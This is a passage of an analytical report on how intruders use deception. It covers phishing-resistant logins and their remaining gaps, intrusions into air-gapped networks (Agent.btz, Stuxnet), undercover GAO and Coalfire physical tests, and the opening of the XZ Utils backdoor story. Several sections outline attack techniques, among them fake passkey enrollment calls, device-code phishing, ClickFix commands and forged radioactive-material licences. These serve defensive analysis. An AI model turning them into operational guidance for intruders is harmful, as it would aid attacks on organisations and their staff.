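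|---|---|---|---|
| Code by text message | 100% | 96% | 76% |
| Prompt on a phone | 100% | 99% | 90% |

Some of the targeted attacks came from hackers for hire, who charged about $750 to break into an account and kept trying for a month or more. No user who relied exclusively on hardware keys fell for targeted phishing.

That result may rest on very few people, since only about one user in a million faced such attacks. If attackers had targeted 20 users with keys, and keys failed 10% of the time, as phone prompts did, there would still have been a 12% chance that all 20 escaped (0.9²⁰). The design of the keys is a stronger reason than this result to expect them to work.

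Microsoft's *Extortion and ransomware drive over half of cyberattacks* (2025) recommends phishing-resistant logins, but its statement that multi-factor authentication can block over 99% of identity-based attacks covers multi-factor logins in general. If most of those attacks were automated password guessing, a text-message code would have blocked almost as many as a security key. In its yearly report, Microsoft (2026) still counts phishing-resistant logins and passkeys among the best safeguards and describes people as a heavily exploited way in.

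### Deceiving an employee and breaching a company

The texts to Twilio and Cloudflare were part of a much larger campaign that had been running since at least March 2022. *0ktapus campaign*, an analysis by the security company Group-IB, reports 169 false web addresses and 9,931 stolen logins, of which 5,441 included a second-factor code. Group-IB identified 136 victim organisations, including Cloudflare, although the attackers never got into Cloudflare's systems. The total is therefore the number of organisations whose employees gave away their logins, which is higher than the number breached.

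A phishing attack leads to a breach only if someone is deceived and what they give away is enough to get in. A large company can hardly prevent employees from being deceived, but Cloudflare had made sure that a password alone was not enough. Even if training had halved the number of employees who were fooled, the attackers would still have had one or two passwords, and training often achieves much less than that.

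Cloudflare also did not reprimand the three employees. It encourages staff to send reports to its security team even though more than 90% turn out to be harmless, and on 20 July staff reports gave the team an early warning.

The rate at which people fall for a deception is a poor measure of the risk of a break-in unless we also know what those people can give away. An employee at a company that uses hardware keys may still be able to register a new key, approve an application or run a program.

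### What the keys leave open

Attackers have turned more to voice calls. Microsoft (2026) reports in its review of the second quarter of 2026 that malicious calls through Teams, its workplace chat and calling service, had risen to nearly ten times their mid-2025 level. Phishing linked to Tycoon2FA, a criminal service that relays passwords and codes, fell by 92%, from an average of 15.1 million messages a month in late 2025 to 1.2 million in June 2026. But Microsoft had disrupted that service in March, and many callers still ask for ordinary passwords and codes, so hardware keys may have had little to do with either change.

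Companies need a way to let people back in when they lose a key. Extra login checks often cause trouble for genuine users. In one Google experiment, 38% did not have access to their phone when asked to use it. Doerfler and colleagues found that 52% of legitimate users failed to sign in when challenged, although 97% got into their accounts within a short time. Companies therefore keep other ways to sign in, and attackers can target those, as the callers did at MGM's help desk.

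Some attackers exploit the rollout of passkeys. Bordjiba (2026), in *Vishing actors target Entra passkey enrollment*, describes callers who have been telling employees since April that they need to set up a passkey. A fake Microsoft page collects the employee's password and code, then leads the employee through set-up steps that do nothing while the attackers register their own passkey on the real account. Microsoft sends a genuine notice that a passkey has been added, which the employee expects. Bordjiba, writing for Okta, reconstructed much of this from the attackers' code and had not observed them taking over a Microsoft account.

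This method requires an account that still accepts a password and code, so companies are most exposed while they are switching to passkeys, as many now are. Pomaranski's *Can passkeys be phished?* reports that Microsoft made passkeys the default for its business logins in September 2026 and will stop sending codes by text and voice call in February 2027. If attackers register a passkey, changing the password will not remove it. TechRadar's *This new malware can use Google passkeys* describes a demonstration in which a criminal tool created a passkey six seconds after logging in.

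Hardware keys also protect only the login, so a thief who copies the session token afterwards does not need the key. Okta's *EvilProxy phishing campaign leverages convincing impersonations of enterprise applications* describes a service that captures tokens by relaying logins. A hardware key stops this attack because the relayed login fails, but malware on the employee's computer can still copy a token after a genuine login.

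Software often logs in to other software with tokens too, and this doesn't require anyone to tap a security key. Cloudflare disclosed in February 2024 that intruders had entered its internal wiki the previous November. They used a token and other credentials that had been stolen in a breach of Okta and that Cloudflare had failed to replace.

An employee can also give an attacker access on a genuine page. To log in on a device without a convenient keyboard, Microsoft users can enter a short code on its website from another device. An attacker can start such a login on his own computer and persuade an employee to enter the code. The employee is at Microsoft's real address, so his hardware key works normally, and Microsoft then gives the attacker's program access to the employee's account. The Salesforce thefts of 2025 exploited a similar weakness, since employees approved the callers' altered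 application themselves.

Microsoft (2026) found this technique in one of several intrusions it had traced since May, in which the callers often said they were calling about passkey set-up. In another intrusion, the attackers probably relayed an ordinary login. They completed the second factor within about a minute and were requesting access to the company's document sites ten minutes later. A hardware key would have stopped the relay but not the misuse of the device code. Companies can prevent that misuse by blocking device codes for employees who do not need them.

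Finally, an attacker can ask the employee to run a program. The phishing page shown to Cloudflare's employees was designed to download AnyDesk, a legitimate remote-access tool, after the victim entered a code. None of them reached that step, and Cloudflare says its security software would have blocked the installation. In a newer trick called ClickFix, a web page displays a fake problem and instructions to fix it by running a command.

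In 2025, Microsoft reported heavy use of ClickFix. Its investigators also found that 28% of breaches began with phishing or other social engineering, compared with 18% that began through unpatched web systems. A malicious program on an employee's computer can use any account the employee has already signed in to with a security key, so companies also have to control which programs their computers will run.

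## Isolated and classified networks: whether company figures carry over

Most breach statistics describe ordinary companies, whose employees read emails from strangers and answer the phone. Armed forces, intelligence agencies and nuclear plants keep their most sensitive systems on separate networks and vet the people who use them. In the two best-known intrusions into such networks, people apparently carried the malicious code in. Evidence that an intelligence service had recruited the carrier exists only for the intrusion at Iran's Natanz nuclear plant, and experts dispute part of that evidence.

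### What an air gap changes

A network is air-gapped if it has no connection to the internet or to any other network that outsiders can reach. Attackers cannot scan it for unpatched devices the way states now scan companies' firewalls and VPN gateways. They also cannot log in from abroad with a stolen password or send its users a link to a fake login page. Something physical usually has to cross the gap, such as a USB drive, a laptop or new equipment.

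By Verizon's definition, almost every intrusion into an air-gapped network would involve the human element, because the attack cannot progress until somebody plugs something in. But a figure close to 100% would not mean that the staff were easy to deceive, because it would include cases where nobody was deceived, such as a technician who moves files between two networks as part of his job and does not know that his drive is infected.

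The security company ESET examined 17 sets of malware that attackers built over 15 years to spy on air-gapped networks. According to SecurityWeek, all 17 used USB drives. ESET included only malware that set up a hidden channel between the isolated network and the attacker, so its survey omits employees who copy files themselves and equipment that spies alter before delivery.

Some of these programs ran on the isolated side without anyone opening a file. *Jumping the air gap* (Dorais-Joncas and Muñoz, 2022) lists automated execution among the ways they first ran there. ESET attributes the attackers' success to outdated systems as well as poor employee habits. TechRadar's *European government systems hit by air-gap malware attack* describes a more recent use of the method, in which a group called GoldenJackal stole data from European governments' air-gapped systems at least three times.

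### The US military's classified networks, 2008

In October 2008, analysts at the National Security Agency (NSA) noticed that a program inside a classified US military network was trying to contact its maker. Nakashima's *Cyber-intruder sparks massive federal response* (2011) reports that the program had infected both SIPRNet, which carries secret material, and JWICS, which carries top-secret material. The article draws on interviews with two dozen officials and other people who knew about the case. The program was a worm called Agent.btz, which spreads mainly through removable drives (MITRE ATT&CK, *Agent.btz*, 2017). An infected computer copied the worm onto any drive plugged into it, and the drive then infected the next computer.

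The Pentagon kept the details of the infection secret until 2010, when Lynn, the deputy defence secretary, published *Defending a New Domain*. Lynn (2010) wrote that the infection began when someone inserted a drive into a military laptop at a base in the Middle East, and that a foreign intelligence agency had put the code on the drive. He called it the most significant breach of US military computers ever. The Center for Homeland Defense and Security quotes him as saying that the person was using the drive to move data from an unclassified network to a classified one. Until then, he said, "we did not think our classified networks could be penetrated".

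Accounts differ on how the drive became infected. Officials told Nakashima that somebody had probably used it in an internet café in Afghanistan, where the largest number of infections occurred. Business Insider's *The Russians reportedly once used an ingenious tactic* repeats the account in Fred Kaplan's book *Dark Territory*, in which Russian agents planted infected drives in kiosks near NATO's headquarters in Kabul and hoped that a soldier would buy one.

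If the café version is right, the attackers used the carrier without his knowledge, but nobody deceived him. In the kiosk version, the buyer fell for a trap, which Verizon's coding scheme would call baiting. Neither version involves recruitment or a persuasive conversation. Investigators collected thousands of drives but never identified the first one, so neither version has been confirmed. One former official was fairly confident that somebody had gone to a kiosk and done something he should not have.

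The worm may not have been aimed at the US military. It had been circulating on the internet for months. For *Insiders Doubt 2008 Pentagon Hack Was Foreign Spy Attack*, Shachtman (2010) interviewed officers who had helped remove it and hesitated to blame a hostile government. The worm was a variant of an older one that the security firm Symantec had rated a very low risk. The classified networks had only minimal connections to the public internet, so it could hardly have sent anything out. Lynn told Shachtman that it "was tied to a foreign intelligence service" but would not say how he knew. Russia denied involvement, and officials told Nakashima they had found no evidence of secrets reaching an enemy.

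If the doubters are right, the case is little evidence of how spies prefer to get in, but it does show that the networks were poorly hardened. An unremarkable worm had reached top-secret computers, perhaps by accident. Shachtman points out that the military could have contained it by switching off a Windows feature that automatically starts programs on a drive. General Kevin Chilton, who headed the command responsible for network defence, could not find out how many computers the military had, even after more than a month. The clean-up took nearly 14 months.

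The Pentagon banned the drives from November 2008 to February 2010. The ban was unpopular with officers in the field, many of whom used drives to download combat imagery or share reports because they needed to move data between isolated systems.

### How Stuxnet got into Natanz

Natanz, an underground plant where Iran enriches uranium, also had no internet connection. Stuxnet, a malicious program widely attributed to the United States and Israel, sabotaged the plant's centrifuges through the industrial computers controlling them. In *To Kill a Centrifuge*, the control-systems expert Ralph Langner (2013) distinguishes two versions of the program. The earlier version tried to damage the centrifuges by raising the gas pressure inside them, and the later one by changing their speed. The two versions may also have entered the plant by different routes.

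The claim that a recruited person carried the code in comes from the Dutch newspaper *de Volkskrant*. According to its first report, summarised in NL Times' *Netherlands played crucial role in sabotaging Iran's nuclear program* (2019), an agent of the Dutch intelligence service AIVD infiltrated the plant in 2007. The trade publication Computable adds that he was an Iranian engineer who posed as a mechanic from a front company and brought in a USB stick that September.

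In January 2024 the newspaper changed several of these details. It now named the courier as Erik van Sabben, a Dutch engineer who worked for a transport company in Dubai. According to SecurityWeek's *Dutch Engineer Used Water Pump to Get Billion-Dollar Stuxnet Malware*, a source said the code was on a water pump he installed. DutchNews' *Dutch engineer carried out Iranian nuclear sabotage* (2024) reports that the AIVD recruited him in 2005, and that he did business in Iran and had an Iranian wife with family there.

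If this account is right, the AIVD persuaded Van Sabben to work for it, and he got into the plant by deception, appearing to be an ordinary engineer. He may also have been deceived, since Computable reports that he probably did not know the details of what he was doing. Even his employers may not have known all the details. Iran Daily's *Americans played Dutch over Stuxnet* cites the newspaper's finding that the Dutch services knew about the sabotage but not that their agent was carrying Stuxnet.

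The story has weaknesses. Langner objected that "a water pump cannot carry a copy of Stuxnet", although a memory stick or laptop brought by an engineer to set up the pump could. Michael Hayden, then head of the CIA, would not confirm the pump story because the information was still classified. Retellings also disagree about when Van Sabben died in a motorcycle accident, which was two weeks after the attack according to SecurityWeek and two years after the operation according to Computable. Erasmus University Rotterdam's *The Stuxnet Operation* describes a dispute over how much the Dutch services knew and whether they had properly informed ministers and parliament.

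Arms Control Wonk's *Sabotage! Dutch-style* (2008) discusses a report in another Dutch newspaper, *De Telegraaf*, that the AIVD had infiltrated Iran's arms industry to sabotage it and had recently withdrawn an agent. That report appeared about two years before the public heard of Stuxnet. It makes the story of a Dutch agent in Iranian industry more credible, but it does not show what he carried or whether he entered Natanz.

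There is no sign that the attackers had an agent in the plant for the later version, which they released in several variants in 2009 and 2010. It logged the computers it infected. Virus Bulletin's *Stuxnet infected Natanz plant via carefully selected targets* (2014) reports that Symantec's Liam O'Murchu used these logs to establish that all the infections had started outside Natanz. Kaspersky's *Stuxnet* (2014) identifies the first victims as five Iranian companies, most of which worked in industrial automation. The fifth was probably Kalaye Electric, Iran's main centrifuge manufacturer.

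Langner, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on Stuxnet* (2013), argues that contractors carried Stuxnet into the Natanz plant on mobile devices and USB sticks. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Institute for Science and International Security, 2010) suggested that the plant's own staff could have done so. In both accounts, the carriers would not have known that the attackers were using them.

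It is unclear whether the attackers deceived anyone at the five companies. At one of them, the worm infected its first computer only hours after the attackers finished the variant used there, so it is very unlikely that somebody delivered it on a drive. At Kalaye, it infected three computers on the same day, and at least two of them were apparently servers, so Kaspersky thinks it did not arrive by email. Phishing remains possible at some of the other companies, but nobody has published a phishing message sent to them.

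### Entry without deception

Soviet intelligence read secret American documents for years without deceiving the people who typed them. Between 1976 and 1984, it hid bugs in at least 16 IBM electric typewriters at the US embassy in Moscow and the consulate in Leningrad, apparently by tampering with the machines during shipment. The bugs sensed which keys the typist pressed and transmitted the text by radio. American technicians found them by X-raying the typewriters. The typewriters, though not computers, were isolated machines used for classified work, and better training for the typists would not have helped.

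An opponent can also acquire equipment by accident. In April 2001, an American EP-3E spy plane made an emergency landing in China after colliding with a fighter, and its crew failed to destroy all the secret equipment. In *The Online Threat*, the journalist Seymour Hersh cites current and former officials who said the Navy eventually replaced the aircraft's operating system.

Vetted people sometimes take classified data themselves. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an army intelligence analyst, gave WikiLeaks databases she had copied from SIPRNet. Manning had legitimate access, so she did not need to trick a colleague. emptywheel's *Operation Buckshot Yankee and WikiLeaks* points out that the data left on removable media, which was also how the worm had entered two years earlier. Dark Reading's *Russian Hackers Targeted NSA Employee's Home Computer* (2017) describes an NSA employee who loaded classified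 files onto his home computer, where Russian spies stole them in 2015 without having to enter the NSA's network.

Edward Snowden, who took a large collection of NSA documents in 2013, may have deceived a colleague to get his password. The NSA told Congress that the colleague typed it at Snowden's computer and Snowden captured it. Snowden denies having stolen passwords or tricked co-workers. If the NSA is right, deception can work even among vetted people on an isolated network, though Snowden was himself a vetted insider.

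None of these cases is a remote attack on an isolated network through software alone. An air gap is meant to prevent such attacks, but governments would also have good reasons to keep quiet about one.

### What the NSA's chief hacker said

In a rare public talk in January 2016, *Disrupting Nation State Hackers*, Rob Joyce, the head of the NSA's hacking unit, Tailored Access Operations, advised security staff on how to keep out state hackers. He rejected the idea that states use zero-days as a "master skeleton key", according to Engadget's *Zero-day exploits aren't as important to the NSA as you think* (2016). The Register (2016) quotes him as saying that persistence and focus are enough to get into big corporate networks, and that many other routes are "easier, less risky, and more productive". Those routes included removable media, which are particularly useful against air-gapped systems.

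The talk is weaker evidence for the importance of deception than it may seem. Joyce also mentioned known flaws that companies had not patched as a common route, and attackers can often exploit those without deceiving anyone. His remark about persistence was about corporate networks, and he was speaking to defenders, who can do more about old flaws and careless logins than about flaws they don't know about.

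The NSA also had an interest in playing down its zero-days, since critics wanted it to report them to software makers. Seven months after the talk, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools that apparently came from the NSA. The tools included an exploit for a Cisco firewall flaw that Cisco had not known about. The agency could have used zero-days rarely and still relied on them for its hardest targets.

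### Secrecy and selection

The public knows about the 2008 infection because the worm spread widely and sent out signals, and because Lynn later wrote about it in arguing for a new defence strategy. Stuxnet became public in 2010 after it had spread far beyond its targets. Somebody had submitted the earlier version to VirusTotal, an online malware scanner, in 2007, but according to Langner no antivirus company understood it at the time. If the attackers had stopped with that version, the operation might still be secret.

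This selection probably favours worms spread by USB drives, which leave copies on thousands of computers for researchers to find. A recruited employee who copies a few files and keeps quiet leaves much less evidence, as does a bug planted in a machine that nobody X-rays. Deception could therefore be more or less common than the known cases suggest.

There are also too few known cases to give a reliable percentage. Suppose investigators knew of three intrusions into isolated networks, all involving a recruited insider. Even if these were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be as low as 37%, because at that share the chance of drawing three such cases in a row would still be 5% (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). The known cases are not a random sample, so the real uncertainty is larger.

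### Whether hardening pushes attackers towards people

Some people expect deception to matter more as targets become better defended, because a determined attacker blocked by a firewall will try the next easiest route, and patching a server does not make an employee harder to fool. In Langner's account, the attackers got around the plant's firewalls by infecting less well-defended contractors that had legitimate access. But it is not known whether they deceived anyone at those companies.

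The opposing argument is that an organisation serious enough to isolate its network will usually also guard against its own staff. It checks their finances and foreign contacts before giving them access, which makes them harder for an attacker to recruit. It divides secrets into compartments, so each person sees only what the job requires and an attacker gains little by deceiving one of them. Under a two-person rule, such as the one the NSA announced for its system administrators after Snowden's leaks, nobody can carry out a sensitive action alone. If an attacker has a 10% chance of deceiving each of two people, and they judge independently, the chance of deceiving both is 1%. Strangers also cannot email someone at a terminal that receives no outside mail.

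These measures sometimes fail. Manning and Snowden had both passed their vetting, and soldiers carried drives across the gap because their work required it. But the measures do not have to be perfect to reduce the number of successful deceptions, even if deception then accounts for a larger share of the break-ins that remain. The following figures are invented:

| Breaches in a year | Before hardening | Software hardened | Software and people hardened |
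|---|---|---|---|
| Through software alone | 60 | 6 | 6 |
| Through people | 40 | 50 | 12 |
| Total | 100 | 56 | 18 |
| Share through people | 40% | 89% | 67% |

When the organisations harden only their software, ten of the attackers they would otherwise have stopped get in by deceiving someone. This displacement raises the number of breaches through people from 40 to 50. When the organisations also protect their staff, that number falls to 12, but people still account for 67% of breaches, up from the original 40%.

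No government publishes the counts of intrusions and failed attempts that would show which effect is stronger in classified networks. The Natanz case suggests that a state can still get in through people, but that doing so takes much more effort. If the Dutch reporting is right, the attackers needed a technically trained man with business and family ties in Iran, the help of another country's intelligence service and about two years. The teenagers who called Twitter's employees needed far less. Company statistics mostly record deception like the Twitter calls, so they are a poor guide to how often operations like the one at Natanz succeed.

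## Physical break-ins by hired testers

Some organisations hire testers to try to get into their buildings or deceive their staff, so that they learn of weaknesses before a criminal uses them. Testers who imitate a real attacker without warning the staff are known as a red team. Testers can count their failed attempts, which gives their results an advantage over breach statistics. In published tests, their success rate has ranged from 100% to zero, depending on what they had to do and how the site was guarded, although a common claim is that they nearly always get in.

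### How a test works

The client and the testers first agree on which sites the testers may enter, when, and by what methods. The Iowa court system's 2019 contract with the security company Coalfire is unusually well known because the test led to a lawsuit. The two testers, DeMercurio and Wynn (2026), describe its terms in their court filing, *Plaintiffs' Statement of Facts in Resistance to Motion for Summary Judgment*. They could physically attack three of five listed sites between 6 p.m. and 6 a.m. over six days. They could pick locks but not break windows, and the court officials did not want local police or guards to know about the test in advance.

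The testers also carried a letter of authorisation signed by the client's staff, to show to anyone who stopped them. People in the trade sometimes call it a "get out of jail free" letter.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, runs its own covert tests. *Investigative Operations* (Kutz, 2007) explains that GAO investigators write a step-by-step plan that four managers must approve. The investigators use only public information and make their false documents with materials anyone can buy, so a success shows what a criminal of moderate means could do. When they work away from headquarters, a second team watches nearby and identifies everyone to the police if somebody uncovers the test.

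Many tests depend on a cover role, which gives staff a reason to admit the tester or even help him. GAO investigators posing as a contractor's employees entered two military surplus warehouses and obtained equipment worth about $1.1 million, including body armour and mounts for shoulder-fired missiles. Staff helped them find the items and load the van.

In other tests, the investigator doesn't play a role. He might walk through a public entrance with a banned object in his bag. This tests whether guards pay attention, but it barely tests whether anyone can talk them into something. Test labels can also be misleading. For example, Coalfire's contract listed lockpicking under social engineering, even though it doesn't involve deceiving anyone.

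Success can mean passing the guard, reaching a particular office or obtaining a document. The following official tests used different definitions, so their rates are not directly comparable:

| Date | Task | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Enter federal buildings and airports with false police badges | 21 of 21 sites |
| 2007 | Get a radioactive materials licence for a fake company | 1 of 2 applications |
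| 2015 | Get such a licence, with empty rented premises | 1 of 3 applications |
| 2015 | Carry weapons or fake explosives through airport checkpoints | 67 of 70 attempts |
| 2020–2022 | Order radioactive material with a forged licence | 2 of 3 orders |
| Published 2025 | Carry a knife, baton or pepper spray into federal buildings | 13 of 27 attempts |
| Published 2026 | Carry a knife into veterans' medical facilities | 30 of 30 sites |
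| Published 2026 | Enter nonpublic areas of those facilities | 8 of 16 sites |

### Federal buildings and hospitals

In the oldest and most striking test, carried out in April and May 2000, GAO agents visited the headquarters of the CIA and the FBI, the Pentagon, 16 other federal sites and two airports. They told the guards they were armed police officers, and in most cases showed a false badge and identification they had printed themselves. *Security Breaches at Federal Agencies and Airports* (Hast 2000) reports that nobody challenged these credentials, which did not resemble any genuine ones, and that the agents avoided screening at every site. Sixteen of the 19 federal sites housed a cabinet secretary or agency head, and the agents reached the door of that person's suite at all but the CIA.

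Three of the 21 sites required a second visit, so the agents succeeded on about 21 of 24 visits, or 88%. They exploited an exception in the rules that let armed police skip the screening required of everyone else. The test predates the attacks of September 2001, so it is weak evidence about security at the same entrances today.

Guards at ordinary federal buildings have done better in recent tests, though not well. GAO's *Federal Protective Service* (2025) describes tests at 14 buildings, 11 of them rated high-risk, where contract guards found the banned item in 14 of 27 attempts. In the Federal Protective Service's own tests, the guards it oversees missed the item in about half of 488 tests between 2020 and 2023, and in 35 of 53 tests that GAO reported in 2010.

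The veterans' hospitals and clinics in GAO's *Facility Security* (2026) did worse at finding weapons, but 28 of the 30 had no metal detector. One of the other two had switched its detector off, and at the other the alarm sounded but nobody searched the investigator. Some hospital managers did not want detectors because they would slow visitors down or make the place less welcoming. The Department of Veterans Affairs also has too few police officers, with 58% of its medical facilities short of them according to an internal finding cited in Government Executive's *VA security personnel aren't detecting knives or booze* (2026).

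The attempts to enter nonpublic areas are more relevant to computer access because these areas included staff offices. Locked doors kept the investigators out at five sites, and staff stopped and questioned them at only two.

### Licences for radioactive material

Buying certain radioactive materials in the United States requires a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) or from a state that issues licences under an agreement with it. GAO has tested this system three times, and each later test shows how the previous one had changed the system.

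In 2007, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) obtained a real licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for a company that existed only on paper, without leaving their office. According to PBS (2007), one NRC employee helped fill out the application. When an employee asked to speak to the applicant's boss, the investigator put the call on hold for two minutes, then came back pretending to be the boss. GAO withdrew a second application, made to a state, after the state said it would visit the premises first.

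The NRC then began requiring site visits for unknown applicants and told its staff to stop presuming good faith. In 2015 GAO tried again in three states, this time renting space and leaving it empty. According to *Discussion of GAO Report on NRC's Materials Licensing Program* (Woodward, 2017), two regulators refused after asking detailed questions the investigators could not answer. The third accepted general assurances about safety and handed over the licence at the end of the visit.

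The NRC's White (2016) stressed that GAO had succeeded in only one of three attempts. But GAO explained, in a passage quoted by ASIS International, that it had set out to fail the visit. Even one approval was therefore a bad result, because a patient criminal would have tried to pass by putting some equipment in the room.

For the third test, GAO avoided the regulators. According to NRC's *Response to the 2022 GAO Audit and Investigation*, the investigators set up five shell companies with websites but no premises, and forged licences from images they found online. Two sellers accepted the forgeries. A third order failed because the licence was recognised as fraudulent.

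A seller could defeat this method by asking the regulator whether the licence is real. GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022) recommended requiring that check for the quantities involved, but the commissioners could not agree on a draft rule in 2024 and had taken no further action by March 2026. The site visits had made it harder to deceive the regulator but did not stop an attacker from deceiving the seller.

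### Airport checkpoints

Airport screeners failed 67 out of 70 tests in 2015. Zenko, in *How Not to Red Team*, notes that this figure was leaked and that the auditors had no special training in evading security. They worked for the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, whose office tested checkpoints again at 20 airports in 2017 (DHS OIG, 2019). Those results are classified, but *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports* (Kerley and Cook, 2017) cites a source who said the checkpoints had failed more than half the time. The source answered "You are in the ballpark" when asked whether the failure rate was 80%.

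The inspector general issued the latest known audit in November 2025. CBS News' *A security warning, buried* reports that the audit found serious weaknesses, but gives no success rate. The department restricted one key finding to 13 people, none of them leaders of the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs the checkpoints.

Official tests can also make guards look better than they are. Zenko cites a GAO finding that screeners did better in tests run by local TSA staff than in tests run by outside contractors, partly because they could recognise the local staff. Defense Daily describes another case, in which TSA officials circulated undercover testers' methods and a description of one tester.

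### The arrest of two Coalfire testers

Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn, the Coalfire employees, began with court buildings in Des Moines. They left a business card in one of them, and a court employee congratulated them the next morning. On the night of 10 September 2019 they went to the Dallas County Courthouse in Adel, where they found a door unlocked, locked it, and then got in anyway. By their own account, they deliberately set off the alarm and waited for the police.

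The first officer arrived at about 12:31 a.m. Within ten minutes the testers had come downstairs with their hands raised and given a deputy their letter. A sergeant phoned one of the officials who had signed it, and the official confirmed the test. At 12:54 a deputy told the two men they could leave. They stayed to chat, and two minutes later Sheriff Chad Leonard arrived, told them that the courthouse belonged to the county, not the state courts, and had them arrested.

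The testers spent about 20 hours in jail on charges of burglary and possessing burglar's tools, and a court raised their bonds from $5,000 to $50,000 each. Prosecutors reduced the charges to trespass that October and eventually dropped them, though according to Reason's *Brickbat* (2026) the sheriff still insisted the entry was illegal. The testers sued, and in January 2026 Diaz announced in *Settlement in DeMercurio and Wynn v. Dallas County and Chad Leonard* (2026) that the defendants would pay them $600,000.

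Most of these details come from the testers' side, although their filing cites police body-camera recordings. The sheriff had identified a real weakness in such letters, which protect testers only if their signers have authority over the building. The settlement is not a court ruling on whether the state courts had that authority. The testers say Iowa has since restricted this kind of testing.

The case also shows that a test's result depends on how success is defined. De Mercurio and Wynn (2026), in *De Mercurio and Wynn's Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County*, say they gained access to every facility, but also that a state trooper came across them in the Judicial Branch Building in Des Moines and let them continue after checking their authorisation. A burglar would have had to escape from the trooper or deceive him. The same test could therefore be recorded as a success at every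 site or as one in which officers found the intruders at two sites. In Adel, however, the testers chose to wait, and a burglar might have left before the police arrived.

The sergeant's phone call was a sensible check, but such a call is worthless if an impostor can choose who answers. The GAO investigator who posed as his own boss in 2007 exploited that weakness. An officer or guard needs to get the number from somewhere other than the letter.

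### Whether testers nearly always get in

Nuclear sites are the clearest counterexample. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stages mock armed assaults on power plants and on facilities that handle weapons-usable material. Its *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* lists 33 such exercises in 2025. The defence was effective in 30, marginal in one and ineffective in two. No year since 2018 has had more than two ineffective exercises, and 2020 and 2024 had none.

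Nuclear plants did not always do this well. *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* (Lyman, 2026) reports that 27 of 57 plants tested by 1998 had failed, even though their owners had strengthened security beforehand. Lyman, who works for the Union of Concerned Scientists and has long campaigned for stricter rules, puts the later failure rate at about 5% to 10% of plants a year. After the current three-year cycle ends in 2028, the NRC plans to switch to observing exercises that the plants run themselves. If the airport tests are a guide, the published results may then improve without security improving.

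In these exercises, testers attack by force, and they often lose to guards who expect them and have trained for the attack. The results do not show that deception would fail at these plants, because guards who can stop an armed team might still admit a man with a false badge.

Several biases make testers look more successful than a real intruder would be. Testers have less reason to tell stories of failure, which are less entertaining and worse advertising. The deputies in Adel, for example, asked the testers for their craziest story. Many of the tested sites, such as hospitals and benefit offices, are easier to enter because they have to admit strangers all day, and GAO warns that its samples of buildings do not represent all such facilities.

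The lack of punishment matters even more. Suppose that guards catch an intruder on 10% of visits. A tester who is caught once in ten visits only has to explain the visit, and can still report a 90% success rate. A spy making ten visits has a 65% chance of being caught at least once (1 − 0.9¹⁰), and may have to give up after the first arrest. Testers can therefore be much bolder, which probably helps them seem legitimate.

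Other conditions limit testers. They cannot threaten or bribe people, they usually have only a few days, and GAO's investigators work without inside information. The intelligence services that reportedly placed an engineer in Natanz took about two years. The tests are therefore a better guide to what a moderately capable criminal could do at an ordinary building than to what a state could do at a secret one.

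Testers nearly always succeeded in carrying a hidden object past airport screeners in 2015 or through a hospital entrance without a working detector. They succeeded less often when regulators visited the premises or when doors were locked.

### What requires a person on site

Much of this work could be done from a desk. Before the 2000 visits, GAO's agents gathered information about the sites from public sources and by phoning under a pretext. Investigators obtained the 2007 licence using only documents and phone calls. When a military official asked why a supposed buyer of surplus equipment had no credit history, an investigator talked his way past the question and supplied a false utility bill.

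After hurricanes Katrina and Rita, GAO investigators applied for disaster aid under invented identities. The government's website checked their data and rejected them, but they then registered by telephone and received several cheques.

| Task in the tests | What it required |
|---|---|
| Learn about a site in advance | Public records and phone calls |
| Obtain the 2007 licence | Documents and a voice |
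| Order material with a forged licence | Documents and a website; a person only to take delivery |
| Pass a regulator's site visit | Premises and a person who can answer questions |
| Enter an office or remove equipment | A person with a plausible role |
| Carry an object through a checkpoint | Almost any person |

Someone usually also has to be on site to plant a listening device or, as in the attacks on isolated networks, to bring in an infected drive. But that person need not have planned the operation. The airport auditors' lack of special training suggests that an attacker could hire somebody for the simplest tasks, and a courier or cleaner might not know what he was carrying. A regulator's questions are much harder to delegate, because the helper has to understand the story well enough to defend it. Any helper can also be arrested and questioned, which gives investigators a lead that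 a phone call from abroad may not.

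## XZ Utils, 2021–2024: trust won from an open-source maintainer

Between October 2021 and March 2024, someone using the name Jia Tan rose from unknown volunteer to co-maintainer of XZ Utils, a free file compression program that many versions of Linux include. He then hid a back door in it that could have let him run commands on a large number of servers. An engineer noticed it about a month later, before it had reached most Linux users. As far as anyone knows, Tan communicated with the people who trusted him only in writing.

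*Open-Source Supply Chain Security* (Cox, 2026) defines a software supply chain attack as "the nefarious alteration of trusted software before delivery". The back doors in XZ and in SolarWinds' updates both fit this definition. The XZ attack is easier to trace because the project's developers worked on an open mailing list, where anyone can read much of what Tan and his apparent helpers wrote.

### Useful work and complaints from strangers

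Lasse Collin had maintained XZ Utils since 2009 as an unpaid hobby. Anyone can propose a change to an open-source program, but only a maintainer can accept it and publish a new version. Jia Tan sent his first change, a harmless settings file, on 29 October 2021. Collin accepted one of his contributions the following February.

Przymus and Durieux studied 1,020 recorded changes to the project and 307 mailing-list messages for *Wolves in the Repository* (2025). They found that Tan worked mostly on documentation and translations, which earned him credit without attracting much scrutiny. He also reviewed other people's code, reasonably well even when the changes were complicated, and later answered users' questions. Only eight of his changes were malicious, all made in 2024.

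The *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), compiled by the programmer Russ Cox, records complaints that began in April 2022, when someone called Jigar Kumar objected that Collin had not accepted one of Tan's changes. Collin had already accepted four others. On 19 May, a person using the name Dennis Ens asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version of XZ. Collin apologised for being slow and said that Tan might have a bigger role in future.

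The messages became harsher in June. Kumar wrote that there would be no progress without a new maintainer. Collin replied that he had not lost interest, but that his "ability to care has been fairly limited", mostly because of long-term mental health issues. Ens said he was sorry to hear it, added that "the community desires more", and suggested that Collin hand over part of the work. On 29 June Collin told the list that Tan was "practically a co-maintainer already".

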